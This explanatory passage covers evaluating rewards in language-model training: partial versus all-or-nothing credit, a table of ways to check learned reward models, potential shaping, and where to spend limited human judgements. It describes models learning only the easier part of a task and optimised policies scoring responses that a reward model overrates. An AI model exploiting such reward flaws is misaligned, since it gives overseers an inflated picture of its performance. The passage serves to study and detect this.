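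Partial credit can also lead a model to learn only the easier part of a task. The same paper trained a language model on prompts with two added instructions, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the other gave 1 only for following both. When one instruction was much easier at the start, the model with partial credit sometimes learned only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward taught both. Rewarding code for each test it passes could have a similar effect. But with an all-or-nothing reward, a model that almost never passes every test gets almost no reward to learn from.

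### What carries over from hand-written rewards

| Measure | With a learned reward | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the reward | Only indirectly, by editing one feature of a response and seeing how the reward changes | The network has millions or billions of weights |
| Solving for the best policy | No | There are far too many possible responses |
| Comparing rankings with a person's | Yes, using the current policy's own responses | The responses change during training |
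| Computing a distance | Yes, if there is a second reward to compare with | The second reward is often another learned model |
| Training a policy and judging it | Yes, with people reading many responses together | Cost, and flaws that are hard to see |
| Strengthening the optimiser | Yes, starting with best-of-$n$ | The independent measure may share the reward model's errors |

One part of the distance calculation becomes easier when a response is a single action that ends the run, because potential shaping can then only add the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt. The evaluator can remove that amount by subtracting the average reward for the prompt, then correlate what is left, without needing a transition model. The covariance procedure for comparing two reward models also removes these per-prompt differences, because it compares only responses to the same prompt.

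The harder problem is finding an independent standard. A hand-written reward for a small grid can be checked against a true metric that everyone accepts. For stories or robot housework, the standard is either human judgement, which takes people's time, or another model trained on similar data. An evaluator who can collect only a limited number of human judgements should therefore use most of them on the responses that the reward model scores highest after training, since those are the ones it is most likely to have overrated.
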